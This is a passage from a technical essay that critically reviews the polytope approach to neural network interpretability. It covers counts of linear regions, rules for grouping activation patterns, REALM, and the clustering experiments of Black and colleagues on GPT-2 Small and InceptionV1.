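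Whether a neuron is on also depends on which other features are present. After LayerNorm, the first entry is 1.41 when fur is present alone and 1 when wheels are also present, so a neuron that reads this entry and subtracts 1.2 is on in the first case and off in the second. LayerNorm thus removes the pattern's dependence on overall length within a layer but makes it depend on the mixture of features.

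LayerNorm is also a nonlinearity. *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, another post from Conjecture, points out that normalisation keeps the direction of vectors but bends the flat boundaries of polytopes. LayerNorm can even replace the usual activation function in a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. An exact account of a transformer would therefore need regions with curved sides.

*Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model with little loss of accuracy. For GPT-2 XL, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rises by 0.03. Researchers could use such models to look for meanings that depend on the scale of activations. Finding none would be hard to interpret, though, because the models first learned their representations with LayerNorm.

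### Measuring the change in the function

Another commenter asked what polytopes add to describing the functions that the layers compute. Each polytope corresponds to one linear piece of such a function. One could measure how much the function's derivative varies between two inputs instead of counting the boundaries between them. This also works for smooth activation functions, which have no sharp boundaries. The commenter found the scaling experiment unsurprising, because it gives later layers values outside the range they received during training.

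In a ReLU network, the derivative inside a polytope is the polytope's matrix, so the proposed measurement directly gives the change in the matrix, which the Hamming distance only estimates. In the two-neuron network, switching h₁ changes the derivative by (2, 2), which has length 2.83, while switching h₂ changes it by (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. The Hamming distance treats these changes as equal because each crosses one boundary.

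Sharkey replied that soft codes extend polytopes to smooth functions. He also rejected the commenter's account of a feature as a description of the inputs that most strongly activate some part of a layer, an assumption his team wanted to relax. He agreed that the scaling result is unsurprising from many points of view, and said it should surprise only someone who holds the directions view without limiting its range. These replies do not show that counting boundaries is better than measuring the derivative.

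Patterns do have some advantages. One run of the network gives the whole pattern, whereas the matrix from the input of inception5a to InceptionV1's 1,000 class scores has about 41 million entries. A pattern also records the pathway, which the derivative of the output can miss. In the three-neuron network, the derivative is zero in four polytopes, but different neurons are on in each. These differences may not matter for meaning. *On polytopes*, a later critique, calls the exact regions "to leading order, a geometric form of noise", but describes a weaker, statistical version of the idea as promising.

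### From similar maps to a shared meaning

The last step of the argument connects how a network transforms its inputs to what those inputs mean. Black and colleagues reason that a network can treat two inputs with similar meanings alike simply by sending them to nearby polytopes. They add that networks are approximately smooth functions, so a network should treat inputs in a small enough region of activation space alike, and those inputs probably have similar meanings.

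Two inputs can share the same map and still differ in meaning. A classifier with no ReLUs has a single polytope covering its entire input space, yet it can separate cats from dogs. Inputs with the same meaning must therefore be close together as well as have similar maps. But a smooth network already treats nearby inputs similarly, with or without polytopes, and Black and colleagues themselves cite this as the reason nearest-neighbour search works. Polytopes add something only if their boundaries show where meaning changes better than ordinary distance does.

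Polytopes can also share a meaning without being close together. Two photographs of cats can be far apart in pixel space, and Black and colleagues describe how a network could use the different maps of distant polytopes to send both photographs to similar places in a later layer. They call this representational convergence, and they call the opposite process, in which nearby inputs end up far apart, representational divergence. "Cat" might therefore correspond to many scattered groups of polytopes in an early layer and to one group in a late layer, so a polytope group can be a unit of meaning only relative to a layer.

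Researchers also have to choose how large a group should be, because each polytope may closely resemble its neighbour while the first and last in a long chain have little in common. Even a small group may not represent a single feature. Sharkey explained that the "one thing" a region means could be a combination of features at a lower level of abstraction, which makes it hard to build descriptions by combining groups.

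### Three predictions

Black and colleagues derived three predictions from their argument:

1. A polysemantic direction overlaps with several polytope groups, each of which has a single meaning.
2. Polytope boundaries are denser between inputs with different features than between inputs with similar ones.
3. When someone scales an activation vector, the predicted class tends to change where the vector crosses a region dense in boundaries.

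They reported evidence for the first two and only partial support for the third. They said they were not sure whether the gains justified giving up globally valid directions for locally valid ones.

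## The number of polytopes and the need to group them

A network with N neurons has 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, because each neuron can be on or off. For 300 neurons, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these patterns never occur, but there are usually still far too many polytopes to study one at a time. Black and colleagues therefore worked with clusters of patterns, and they thought the choice of clustering algorithm was unimportant. Whether the choice matters depends on how many polytopes there are, how many of them contain real inputs, and how much their maps differ.

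### The count for one layer

Suppose we add a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₂), to the same layer of the earlier two-neuron network. Its boundary is the horizontal axis. The three boundaries enclose a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, ½), and six more regions surround it. Three neurons have eight possible activation patterns, but there are only seven polytopes. The missing pattern is 100, which requires x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 1. The first two conditions keep both coordinates at or below zero, so their sum can't exceed 1.

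The count for more lines follows from adding them one by one. The Nth line crosses each of the N − 1 earlier lines once, and these crossings divide it into N pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the Nth line adds N regions, and the total goes 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. With d inputs instead of two, the boundaries are hyperplanes. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into pieces, and each piece again adds one region. Working this through gives the maximum number of polytopes for one layer:

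C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. A layer reaches this maximum unless its hyperplanes are arranged in a special way, for example if two are parallel or if three lines in the plane meet at a point. Hanin and Rolnick note that a one-layer network with random weights and biases therefore has exactly this many polytopes.

| Neurons (N) | Inputs (d) | Conceivable patterns | Maximum number of polytopes |
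|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,051 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 3,072 | 768 | 2³⁰⁷² | about 2²⁴⁸⁷ |

The formula rules out almost all conceivable patterns when there are two inputs, and none when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because every combination of on and off then occurs somewhere. The last row has the dimensions of one layer of neurons in GPT-2 Small, and its patterns are the signs of the pre-activations. For that layer, the formula rules out all but one in 2⁵⁸⁵ of the conceivable patterns, and the number of patterns left has 749 digits.

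### How depth multiplies polytopes

A deep network can have many more polytopes than a single layer with the same number of neurons. A small example with one input shows why:

y = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

As x goes from 0 to ½, y rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes from ½ to 1, y falls back to 0. The two neurons have in effect folded the interval in half, since x and 1 − x give the same y. If y feeds a second copy of this pair, the second copy switches at y = ½, which corresponds to both x = ¼ and x = ¾, and the interval now has four polytopes. A third copy makes eight. Ten copies use 20 neurons and divide the interval into 1,024 polytopes, whereas 20 neurons in one layer could make at most 21.

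Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2014) and Montúfar and colleagues (2014) constructed networks in which the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. Serra and Ramalingam (2018) recount these results in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* and add that some architectures cannot reach the ceiling of 2ᴺ regions, whatever their weights.

### What typical networks do

The folding network needs carefully chosen weights. Its output gets steeper with every copy, reaching a slope of 1,024 after ten, and each new switch must be at a height that all the earlier folds pass through. Hanin and Rolnick argue that ordinary networks are unlikely to have either property. As an input moves along a line, a neuron creates a boundary each time its pre-activation passes zero. It therefore creates many boundaries only if its weighted sum repeatedly crosses the level set by its bias.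 If the bias is random, this requires either very large swings in the sum or close coordination between the swings and the bias.

Their theorem turns this into a limit on the average number of polytopes per unit of volume in input space. When N is at least d, the limit is

(TN)ᵈ / d!

where N counts the neurons in all layers and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. The theorem covers feedforward ReLU networks with a single output in which no two connections share a weight. The weights and biases must be random, with no exact coincidences built in. The gradient of each neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input must stay moderate on average, and the biases must not bunch too tightly around any value. T depends on these last two conditions. The limit also applies only to cubes above a certain size, and an individual network may exceed it because it concerns an average.

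Training could in principle break the conditions by making gradients steep or biases coordinated, so Hanin and Rolnick counted polytopes in trained networks. One network had 96 neurons in three layers of 32 and learned to classify MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Along lines through the origin and a digit, they expected about 96 polytopes and found roughly that number throughout training. They also trained a network of the same size to memorise random labels for points in a plane. They predicted 96²/2 = 4,608 polytopes, compared with 2⁹⁶ conceivable activation patterns. The count rose during training, and rose more when there was more to memorise, but it stayed within a small multiple of its starting value.

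These experiments count polytopes on lines and planes, where d is effectively 1 or 2. In the full input space, d is much larger, and the theorem's limit is too high to help much. The MNIST network has 96 neurons and 784 inputs, so N is smaller than d and the limit is 2⁹⁶. For a ReLU network with 768 inputs and twelve layers of 3,072 neurons, Nᵈ/d! is about 2⁵³⁹⁰. This is a tiny fraction of the 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ conceivable patterns, but still far too many to explain individually.

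For a typical network with a fixed number of inputs, the number of polytopes grows polynomially as neurons are added, and the degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs. With 768 inputs, doubling the number of neurons can multiply the number of polytopes by about 2⁷⁶⁸. Black and colleagues described the growth as exponential, though they noted that there are fewer polytopes than one would naively expect. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem doesn't cover InceptionV1, because its convolutional layers share weights. They believed that similar results hold for convolutional networks but had not checked the details.

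### The polytopes that inputs reach

Most polytopes never contain a real input. A dataset of n inputs can occupy at most n polytopes, and even a trillion is only about 2⁴⁰. Interpreting only the occupied polytopes works only if many inputs share a polytope.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) measures occupancy, the number of different polytopes that a sample reaches divided by the number of inputs in the sample. An occupancy near 1 means that almost every input has its own polytope. On a breast cancer dataset with 114 test cases, two network designs with layers of 25 neurons had occupancies of 0.90 and 0.96. On MNIST, with each image reduced to between 10 and 20 numbers, nearly every one of the 10,000 test images had its own polytope in networks with three layers of 25 or 50 neurons. These networks are tiny by current standards, and according to the paper, the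 problem is likely to be general in convolutional networks.

Researchers interpret a neuron by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common, but they can't do this for a polytope that contains only one input. If that input is a photograph of a dog, the polytope could stand for the dog, the lawn behind it or the light. Explaining the polytope would also help little with new inputs. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input lands in an unseen polytope is the share of inputs so far that are alone in theirs. If 9,500 out of 10,000 images are alone, about 95% of new images will land in polytopes that nobody has explained.

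We can still compute the exact affine map in such a polytope. This map explains how the network processes one input, but we can't use it to recognise the same thing in another input.

Very fine partitions can also make polytopes look more meaningful than they are. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* estimates how many bits of information an input's polytope gives about its class. If every polytope contains only one input, the polytope identifies the class perfectly, whatever the network has learned. In one control experiment, a network with three layers of 25 neurons trained on points from seven classes with shuffled labels. It classified only 15.9% of test points correctly by their true labels, yet its polytopes appeared to carry 2.43 of the 2.64 bits needed to identify the true class. The classes occupied compact areas of the plane, so any sufficiently fine division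 would have separated them. The estimate was a more useful warning of bad training labels in a narrower network, with layers of 5 neurons, where shuffling lowered it from 1.95 to 1.41 bits.

### The polytopes that change the output

A network may apply almost the same map to two inputs in different polytopes. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) tested whether the number of polytopes along a path indicates how nonlinear the network is there. They trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG8 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and also tested VGG8 on a version with 100 categories. For each of 1,024 training images, they drew a closed path through eight copies of the image, each shifted by a few pixels, and made two measurements along the path.

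The first measure was the number of polytopes that the path crosses. The second, called absolute deviation, is calculated on each straight segment of the path. A fully linear network's output would change at a constant rate from one end of the segment to the other, and absolute deviation is the area between that straight line and the network's actual output. It depends on how long the path stays in each polytope and how much the polytopes' maps differ, so a hundred boundaries between nearly identical maps contribute very little.

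The two measurements hardly agreed. Their rank correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 across all the networks, where 1 would mean that they ordered the paths identically and 0 that they had no relation. Gamba and colleagues also made the task harder by giving some training images wrong labels, which forces a network to learn a more convoluted function. With 20% wrong labels, absolute deviation rose on nearly every path in both architectures. The number of polytopes rose on about 95% of paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8.

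The two measures diverged more clearly in larger networks. Gamba and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18 of increasing width with 20% wrong labels. The number of polytopes rose steadily with width. Absolute deviation rose only until the network was just wide enough to fit every training label, the width at which it also made the most mistakes on new images. Beyond that point, wider networks had more polytopes but less nonlinearity, so the maps of neighbouring polytopes must have become more alike.

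This is a problem for using Hamming distance to measure change, because many of the boundaries it counts barely matter. But it could make grouping easier, because if neighbouring maps become more similar as networks grow, a group could contain a great many polytopes without much loss of accuracy. However, the evidence comes from fairly small image classifiers and very short paths, and absolute deviation measures only the outputs, not the pathways that produce them.

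### Ways of drawing the groups

Once someone has chosen which layers to include, the network's weights determine every polytope boundary. Finkel and colleagues prove that in networks without biases, for almost every choice of weights, a small enough change to the weights does not change which activation patterns occur. But grouping the polytopes requires a further rule, and most such rules have settings that the network does not determine.

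The simplest grouping rule uses a **Hamming radius**. It takes one pattern as a centre and includes every pattern that differs from it in at most r positions. The result depends on the centre, and groups with different centres can overlap. It may also depend sharply on r. If 3,072 neurons were each on half the time, independently of one another, two patterns would differ in about 1,536 positions on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. A radius of 1,400 would then include almost no other inputs, while a radius of 1,650 would include almost all of them. Real neurons are correlated, which spreads the distances out and widens the range of radii that could be useful, but the network doesn't determine which one to choose. Like any use of Hamming distance, the rule also counts all neurons equally.

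**Selected neurons or layers.** Polytopes can also be grouped by the states of a few selected neurons, ignoring the rest. Keeping 20 neurons leaves at most about a million groups, however large the network is. Once the neurons are selected, the network determines the groups without any examples, and every possible input belongs to exactly one group. The difficulty is choosing which neurons to keep. In the two-neuron network, switching h₁ changes the map twice as much as switching h₂, which is a reason to keep h₁. In a deep network, the size of the change depends on which other neurons are on, so the best neurons to keep for one input may be the wrong ones for another. Selecting layers involves a similar choice, and keeping only later layers can produce groups that are not convex, as in the earlier example of neuron g.

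**Clustering.** Black and colleagues collected activation patterns from GPT-2 Small on a sample of text, computed the Hamming distance between each pair, and clustered them with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated points without a cluster. This avoids choosing a single radius, but the user still has to choose the minimum number of points in a cluster. The clusters also depend on the sample, because a subject that is rare in the text may not have enough points to form one. Black and colleagues argued that any algorithm would work if it grouped sufficiently nearby patterns. That may be true for very small groups, but it doesn't establish how large a group can grow. The next section discusses whether the patterns in a cluster share a meaning.

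**Similar maps.** The most direct rule compares the affine maps themselves. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* merges two polytopes with matrices M and M′ if

‖M − M′‖ / ½(‖M‖ + ‖M′‖) ≤ ε

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm. The left side is 0 for identical matrices and at most 2. For patterns 11 and 10 of the two-neuron network, whose outputs have the coefficients (1, 3) and (2, 2), it is 0.47. For 11 and 01 it is 1.24, even though both pairs have a Hamming distance of 1.

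Even this small network gives different groups under different settings:

| Rule | Setting | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming radius | Radius 1 around 11 | 11, 10 and 01 together; 00 left out |
| Hamming radius | Radius 1 around 00 | 00, 10 and 01 together; 11 left out |
| Selected neurons | Keep h₁ | 11 with 10; 01 with 00 |
| Selected neurons | Keep h₂ | 11 with 01; 10 with 00 |
| Similar maps | ε = 0.4 | All four separate |
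| Similar maps | ε = 0.5 | 11 with 10; 01 and 00 separate |

At ε = 1.3, pattern 11 would match both 10 and 01, but those two would not match each other. A rule based on similar maps therefore needs a second rule for handling such chains. It also does not depend on where polytopes are, so it can merge two that lie far apart. Because the paper's criterion leaves out the constant terms, it can also merge polytopes whose outputs differ by a fixed amount.

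Merging helped only in small networks. The paper tested it on MNIST, again reduced to between 10 and 20 numbers per image. If every image had its own polytope, the polytopes would appear to give 3.32 bits about the digit. With layers of 15 neurons and ε = 0.5, merging lowered the estimate to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below that maximum. With layers of 50 neurons, merging changed the estimate by at most 0.004 bits, because nearly every occupied polytope had its own map.

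This seems to conflict with Gamba and colleagues' finding that maps become more alike in large networks, but they compared neighbouring polytopes along short paths, while two test images usually have many boundaries between them. The merging rule also requires the same neurons to be on in the last layer, and two images are much less likely to agree on all 50 neurons than on all 15. Some of the failure may therefore come from the rule rather than the network.

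The paper recommends values of ε between 0.2 and 0.5. The estimate still varied by up to 0.30 bits within that range, so the paper treats ε as a choice that researchers should report with their results.

### REALM, a recent attempt

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) replaces a trained network with a small set of linear models, and uses groups of activation patterns, called regimes, to decide which model applies. The patterns come from a second network, the student, which has a single layer of 256 or 512 ReLU neurons and is trained to imitate the original network, the teacher. *REALM* does not group the teacher's own patterns because a deep network has too many, and a trained one may give almost every input a different pattern.

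The method then clusters the student's patterns around K centres, using a modified Hamming distance that gives extra weight to mismatches on neurons that are on, by a factor of 2 on five datasets and 10 on the sixth. Because an input's regime depends only on its pattern, every regime is a union of the student's polytopes. Finally, the method fits a linear model for each regime. An input's prediction is a weighted average of these models' outputs, but one model's weight usually dominates.

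Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tabular datasets cover hourly bicycle rentals, California house prices and types of forest cover. For the first two, the scores below are prediction errors, so lower is better. For forest cover, the score is the AUC, which measures how well a model separates the classes and has a maximum of 1.

| Dataset | Regimes | One linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
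|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing (error) | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| California Housing (error) | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Covertype (AUC) | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so most of the lost accuracy comes from replacing the student's many polytopes with a few linear models. With 30 to 150 regimes, REALM closes about half to three quarters of the gap between a single linear model and the student, but its error on bicycle rentals is still 57% above the student's. These scores compare predictions with the true answers, so they indicate only indirectly how faithfully REALM reproduces the teacher. Two models can have similar overall error but make their mistakes on different inputs.

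For images, REALM used 10 regimes on MNIST, 10 on a collection of flower photographs and 20 on CIFAR-10. It nearly matched the teacher on MNIST. But its linear models for images take their input from a trained convolutional stage rather than from pixels, so the regimes describe only the part of the computation that follows that stage.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the linear models matter by replacing each one with the average answer in its regime. The results got worse on all six datasets, so the linear models improve predictions beyond what knowing an input's regime provides. This is consistent with the idea that a group of polytopes can share an approximate linear map.

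The researchers chose the number of regimes. For bicycle rentals, 10 regimes gave the lowest error of the values they tried, but they used 50 in the main experiment to match the methods they compared it with. For house prices, the error was still falling at 200 regimes, the largest number they tested. They chose 150 because the last 50 reduced the error only slightly and fewer regimes are easier to interpret.

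A larger K also brings back the problem of units with too few examples. The housing data has 13,209 training cases, an average of 88 for each of the 150 regimes. The method requires at least 100 per regime, so it adds artificial cases, which the teacher labels, to smaller regimes. Cheng and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of the method, more regimes also weaken the guarantee that a little noise won't move an input to another regime.

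REALM's regimes thus depend on the student's training, the weight on active neurons, the value of K and the patterns the algorithm starts from. Cheng and colleagues ran each experiment five times and got similar scores on most datasets. The five runs may still have found different regimes, since different ways of dividing up the inputs can support equally good predictions. A stricter test would be to compare the regimes themselves across runs and nearby values of K, and to treat only those that keep reappearing as properties of the network.

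## Whether inputs with similar patterns share a meaning

A polytope group can be a unit of meaning only if the inputs inside it have something in common, however the groups are defined. Researchers had tested a version of this in image classifiers well before 2022, using each picture's class as a stand-in for its meaning. Black and colleagues looked for meanings that nobody had labelled beforehand, in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small.

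### Patterns and classes

Each input to a ReLU network switches on only some of the neurons, and those neurons form a subnetwork. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, guessed that similar subnetworks respond to similar inputs. They trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST and recorded which of the 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer were on for each of the 10,000 test images. They then plotted these patterns in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together. The points formed ten separate clusters, one for each digit. Some images that the network misclassified lay in the wrong cluster, such as a 4 among the 9s.

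Srivastava and colleagues' numerical evidence came from k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar patterns. This method made 158 errors on the test set, compared with the network's 161, so the patterns of a single layer contained nearly all the information about the digit that the network could extract. Black and colleagues later described this work as clustering, although it did not use a clustering algorithm.

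The match was less close on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Here an answer counts as an error only if the true class is not among the five best guesses. One network had an error rate of 19.2%, and nearest neighbours on its activation patterns had 29.2%. For a more accurate network, the rates were 13.5% and 20.4%.

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, studied a wider range of networks. They treated a pattern as a hash code, a short binary label that lets a computer look up similar items quickly. They first measured how often inputs share a pattern, using the redundancy ratio. If n inputs reach m different polytopes, this ratio is (n − m)/n, or one minus the occupancy described earlier. It was close to zero for most of the trained networks, so nearly every image had its own pattern. But it was also close to zero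 for MNIST images in an untrained network, whose boundaries are random, so a unique pattern is not evidence of meaning.

The second test by He et al. was more informative. They grouped MNIST patterns into ten clusters with k-means, which divides points into a fixed number of clusters without using their labels. They then gave each cluster the class that produced the best score and counted the images assigned the right class. They also ran k-nearest neighbours on the same patterns. The table shows each method's error rate.

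| Network | Nearest neighbours, error | K-means, error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 0.67% | 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.68% | 1.04% |
| ResNet-34 | 0.51% | 0.34% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 0.76% | 1.69% |
| DenseNet-28 | 1.41% | 30.13% |

DenseNet-28 is an exception. An image's nearest neighbours nearly always belong to its class, but the ten clusters do not match the ten digits. Perhaps some digits occupy several clumps of patterns, or the patterns for two digits lie close together. Either way, the fact that neighbours share a class does not imply that the class forms one compact group.

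The networks in the table are convolutional and classify MNIST almost perfectly. He and colleagues also tested fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, where they perform much worse. A nearest-neighbour classifier using these networks' activation patterns was only about 50% accurate, roughly the same as the networks. Together with the misplaced 4s, this suggests that inputs with similar patterns share the class the network assigns them, which may differ from the true class but is the right one to track for interpretability.

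How well activation patterns sort images by class depends on the layer. In networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, nearly every CIFAR-10 image had its own first-layer pattern, and those patterns sorted poorly by class. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and the sorting improved. The last hidden layer alone did about as well as the whole network. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, reports a similar finding by Craighero and colleagues, that the number of distinct patterns falls from layer to layer. It also cites Sattelberg and colleagues, who found that the patterns of separately trained networks resemble one another after an affine mapping. If so, the grouping depends more on the data and the task than on the particular training run.

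However, a class is a narrow kind of meaning. Training pushes a classifier to separate its classes, and the output layer can only take weighted sums, so the last hidden layer has to arrange the images by class. We should expect its patterns to reflect that arrangement. We can't tell from these results whether a group of patterns could represent fur, an edge, or another intermediate feature that the network computes.

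### Clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small

Black and colleagues wanted to first find something in a network that clearly has one meaning, and then see how polysemantic directions relate to it. Small regions of activation space were the obvious candidates, so they collected activation vectors and looked for clusters.

For InceptionV1, Black and colleagues used one branch of the layer inception4c. They recorded the output of every channel (one for each detector the layer applies across the image) at one fixed position, which gave one vector per image. For GPT-2 Small, they used text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents. They took 6 evenly spaced tokens (words or word fragments) from each 1,024-token sequence, excluding the first 100 tokens. Each token gave a vector of 3,072 pre-activations from one of the model's MLPs, the layers of neurons that alternate with attention layers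 in a transformer.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of points. Suppose we link any two of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 that are less than a certain distance apart. At a distance of 20, all seven form one chain. If we reduce the distance below 18, 30 drops out. Below 8, the rest split into two groups of three, which stay linked until the distance reaches 1. HDBSCAN keeps groups that persist over a wide range of distances, provided they contain some minimum number of points. Here it would return two clusters and leave 30 unclustered. The full algorithm also adjusts each distance for how crowded the points' neighbourhoods are, so that a few stray points can't connect two clusters.

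Black and colleagues reported that most clusters in both networks had a single meaning. In inception4c, they found clusters for particular types of animal. GPT-2 Small had clusters for dates, slashes in file paths, and the word "is" together with its contraction. Its later layers had clusters for DNA strings and particular emotional states.

They then clustered activation patterns instead of the GPT-2 vectors, using Hamming distance. Some patterns covered several layers, such as layers 7 to 11, which gives 15,360 bits per token. The clusters looked similar in kind to those found with the vectors. In early layers, one cluster contained both "http" and "https". Later layers had clusters for decimal points in numbers, references to figures and tables, spans of time, and the different names medical papers use for groups of patients.

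The last two examples are the most impressive because they group different words that play a similar role. The clusters of decimal points and slashes are less impressive because GPT-2 starts by giving every token a vector that depends on which token it is. Two decimal points therefore have much in common before any neuron activates. A fair baseline would group the tokens by identity alone and count how many of the clusters this reproduces.

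The quality of the clusters is also hard to judge from what Black and colleagues published. They decided what each cluster meant by looking at examples, and they did not report how many clusters there were, what share had a single meaning, or what share of tokens HDBSCAN left out. The cluster ID numbers run as high as 777, so there were probably hundreds, and the paper shows a handful. They picked the InceptionV1 examples at random from the clusters with enough images, which rules out some cherry-picking. But the label of one text cluster ends in a question mark, because they could not decide whether it was about words before commas or conjunctive pronouns. In the cluster for "is", three of the five examples come from the same passage of dialogue, and tokens from one passage are likely to have similar vectors for many reasons besides a shared meaning.

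HDBSCAN may not suit such data either. In the forum discussion, a reader who wanted to run it on GPT-2 Small's token vectors wrote that the maintainer of an HDBSCAN library advised against applying it directly to vectors with 768 entries. The MLP vectors have four times as many entries.

A more basic problem is that these clusters would exist whatever the units are. If features are directions, two tokens with the same features at similar strengths have nearly the same activation vector and may well form a cluster. The approximate smoothness of networks, which Black and colleagues cite, also predicts such clusters without reference to polytopes.

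### Sixty-four directions

Black and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have produced evidence against directions as units of interpretation. They tested the "strong" version of the polytope view, in which even the cleanest directions change meaning at different strengths. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to extract 64 directions from the activations of layer 4 of GPT-2 Small.

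NMF takes a table with one row per token and one column per neuron, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One holds the 64 directions, and the other holds the amount of each direction in each token. Because the directions can't cancel each other out, they often correspond to recognisable parts of the data.

For each direction, Black and colleagues measured its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to the activation vector of every token. They coloured each token by the cluster of its activation pattern. If a direction had several meanings, the tokens most similar to it should have come from several unrelated clusters, shown as different colours.

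Most of the directions instead looked monosemantic, and the same procedure found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. This is evidence against the strong version of their view, but not against their actual proposal. Still, the experiment gave them no reason to prefer polytope groups, because 64 directions did about as well as the clusters by the same informal standard. Directions also have an advantage over clusters, since a token can contain several directions at once but belong to only one cluster.

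The test was somewhat lenient towards directions because the plots show only the tokens with the highest similarities and leave out the smallest clusters. A direction's top tokens could share a meaning even if tokens with lower similarities had several different ones. Black and colleagues cite a warning about this from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which found that a neuron's top examples can suggest a single simple concept when the neuron encodes something far more complex.

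### Splitting one direction by strength

The NMF experiment did not test the first of the three predictions, that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several groups which each have one meaning. Such a test has to start with a direction known to be polysemantic. A commenter in the forum discussion proposed one and distinguished two claims. The first is that a network gives similar inputs similar activation vectors, which the commenter found intuitive. The second is that if we project each input's activation vector onto one polysemantic direction, which gives a single number per input, these numbers will form clusters that each have a clear meaning. The commenter thought the second would be surprising and strong evidence for polytopes, and asked whether the team had looked into it.

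Neuron 233 of inception5a responds to both dog noses and metal poles. If dog noses always gave it an activation between 2 and 3, and metal poles one between 5 and 6, a reader could tell from the activation alone which of the two was in the picture. A later neuron with a threshold of 4 would be off for noses and on for poles, so the boundary would mark a change of meaning along a single direction. A description in terms of directions leaves out this kind of change.

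If features are directions whose strengths vary freely, we have no reason to expect such bands. Suppose neuron 233's activation rises by 0.8 for each unit of dog nose and by 0.5 for each unit of metal pole. A nose of strength 1 and a pole of strength 1.6 would both produce an activation of 0.8, so the ranges for the two features would overlap. The same would be true of any other pair of features that share a neuron.

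A negative result would be harder to interpret. Two polytope groups can be far apart in the full space and still coincide in one projection, as the points (2, 1) and (2, 5) do if we keep only the first coordinate. Mixed projections would show that strength along that one direction isn't enough to determine the meaning, and that the other neurons are needed too. They would not refute the prediction, which requires only that the groups have some overlap with the direction.

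Nobody in the discussion answered the commenter's question, and Black and colleagues report no such test in their paper. Their NMF plots can't substitute for it, because the test depends on vector length, which cosine similarity ignores, and because NMF selects the directions least likely to be polysemantic.

### What random boundaries would produce

Clustering by activation pattern needs a different control, because the Hamming distance between two patterns may reflect little more than the angle between two vectors. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors with probability proportional to the angle between them.

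Take two inputs x and y to a layer, with an angle θ between them, and a neuron with no bias. The neuron gives them different bits if its boundary passes between them. Only the part of its weight vector that lies in the plane of x and y affects the two pre-activations, so we can ignore the other dimensions. In that plane, the boundary is a line through the origin. If the weights point in a random direction, every orientation of the line is equally likely. The line comes back to its starting position after half a turn, which is π radians, and it lies between x and y for θ of that half-turn. Therefore

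probability that a bit differs = θ/π

For inputs 60 degrees apart, the probability is one third. The following table applies the formula to a layer with 3,072 neurons, the number in each MLP of GPT-2 Small, assuming the neurons' weights are independent of one another.

| Angle between inputs | Cosine similarity | Expected number of differing bits | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 171 | 13 |
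| 30° | 0.87 | 512 | 21 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1,024 | 26 |
| 90° | 0 | 1,536 | 28 |

The spread is much smaller than the differences between the rows. At 60 degrees, a standard deviation of 26 bits corresponds to an error of about 1.5 degrees in the angle estimated from the two patterns. A layer of 40 neurons would give an error of about 13 degrees, which may be one reason why patterns from narrow layers sort inputs less well. When a pattern covers several layers of equal width, the Hamming distance reflects the average angle across those layers.

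In a wide layer with random boundaries, clustering by Hamming distance would be almost the same as clustering by angle. Each resulting "polytope group" would contain vectors with similar directions, which should also share a meaning under the directions view. Black and colleagues noted that vectors in nearby polytopes usually have high cosine similarity, but they did not measure how much of their clustering this could explain.

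Trained networks differ from this idealised layer in two ways. First, their neurons have biases, so the boundaries don't pass through the origin and patterns can also depend on an input's length, as they did for (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) in the two-neuron network. This matters less in GPT-2, because LayerNorm gives the inputs to each MLP roughly equal lengths. With random weights and biases, the Hamming distance between inputs of equal length would still depend only on the angle, though the exact formula would no longer hold. Second, training determines where the boundaries lie, and might have placed more of them where meanings change. The Hamming distance would then differ from what the angle predicts, and only such differences could be evidence for polytopes over directions.

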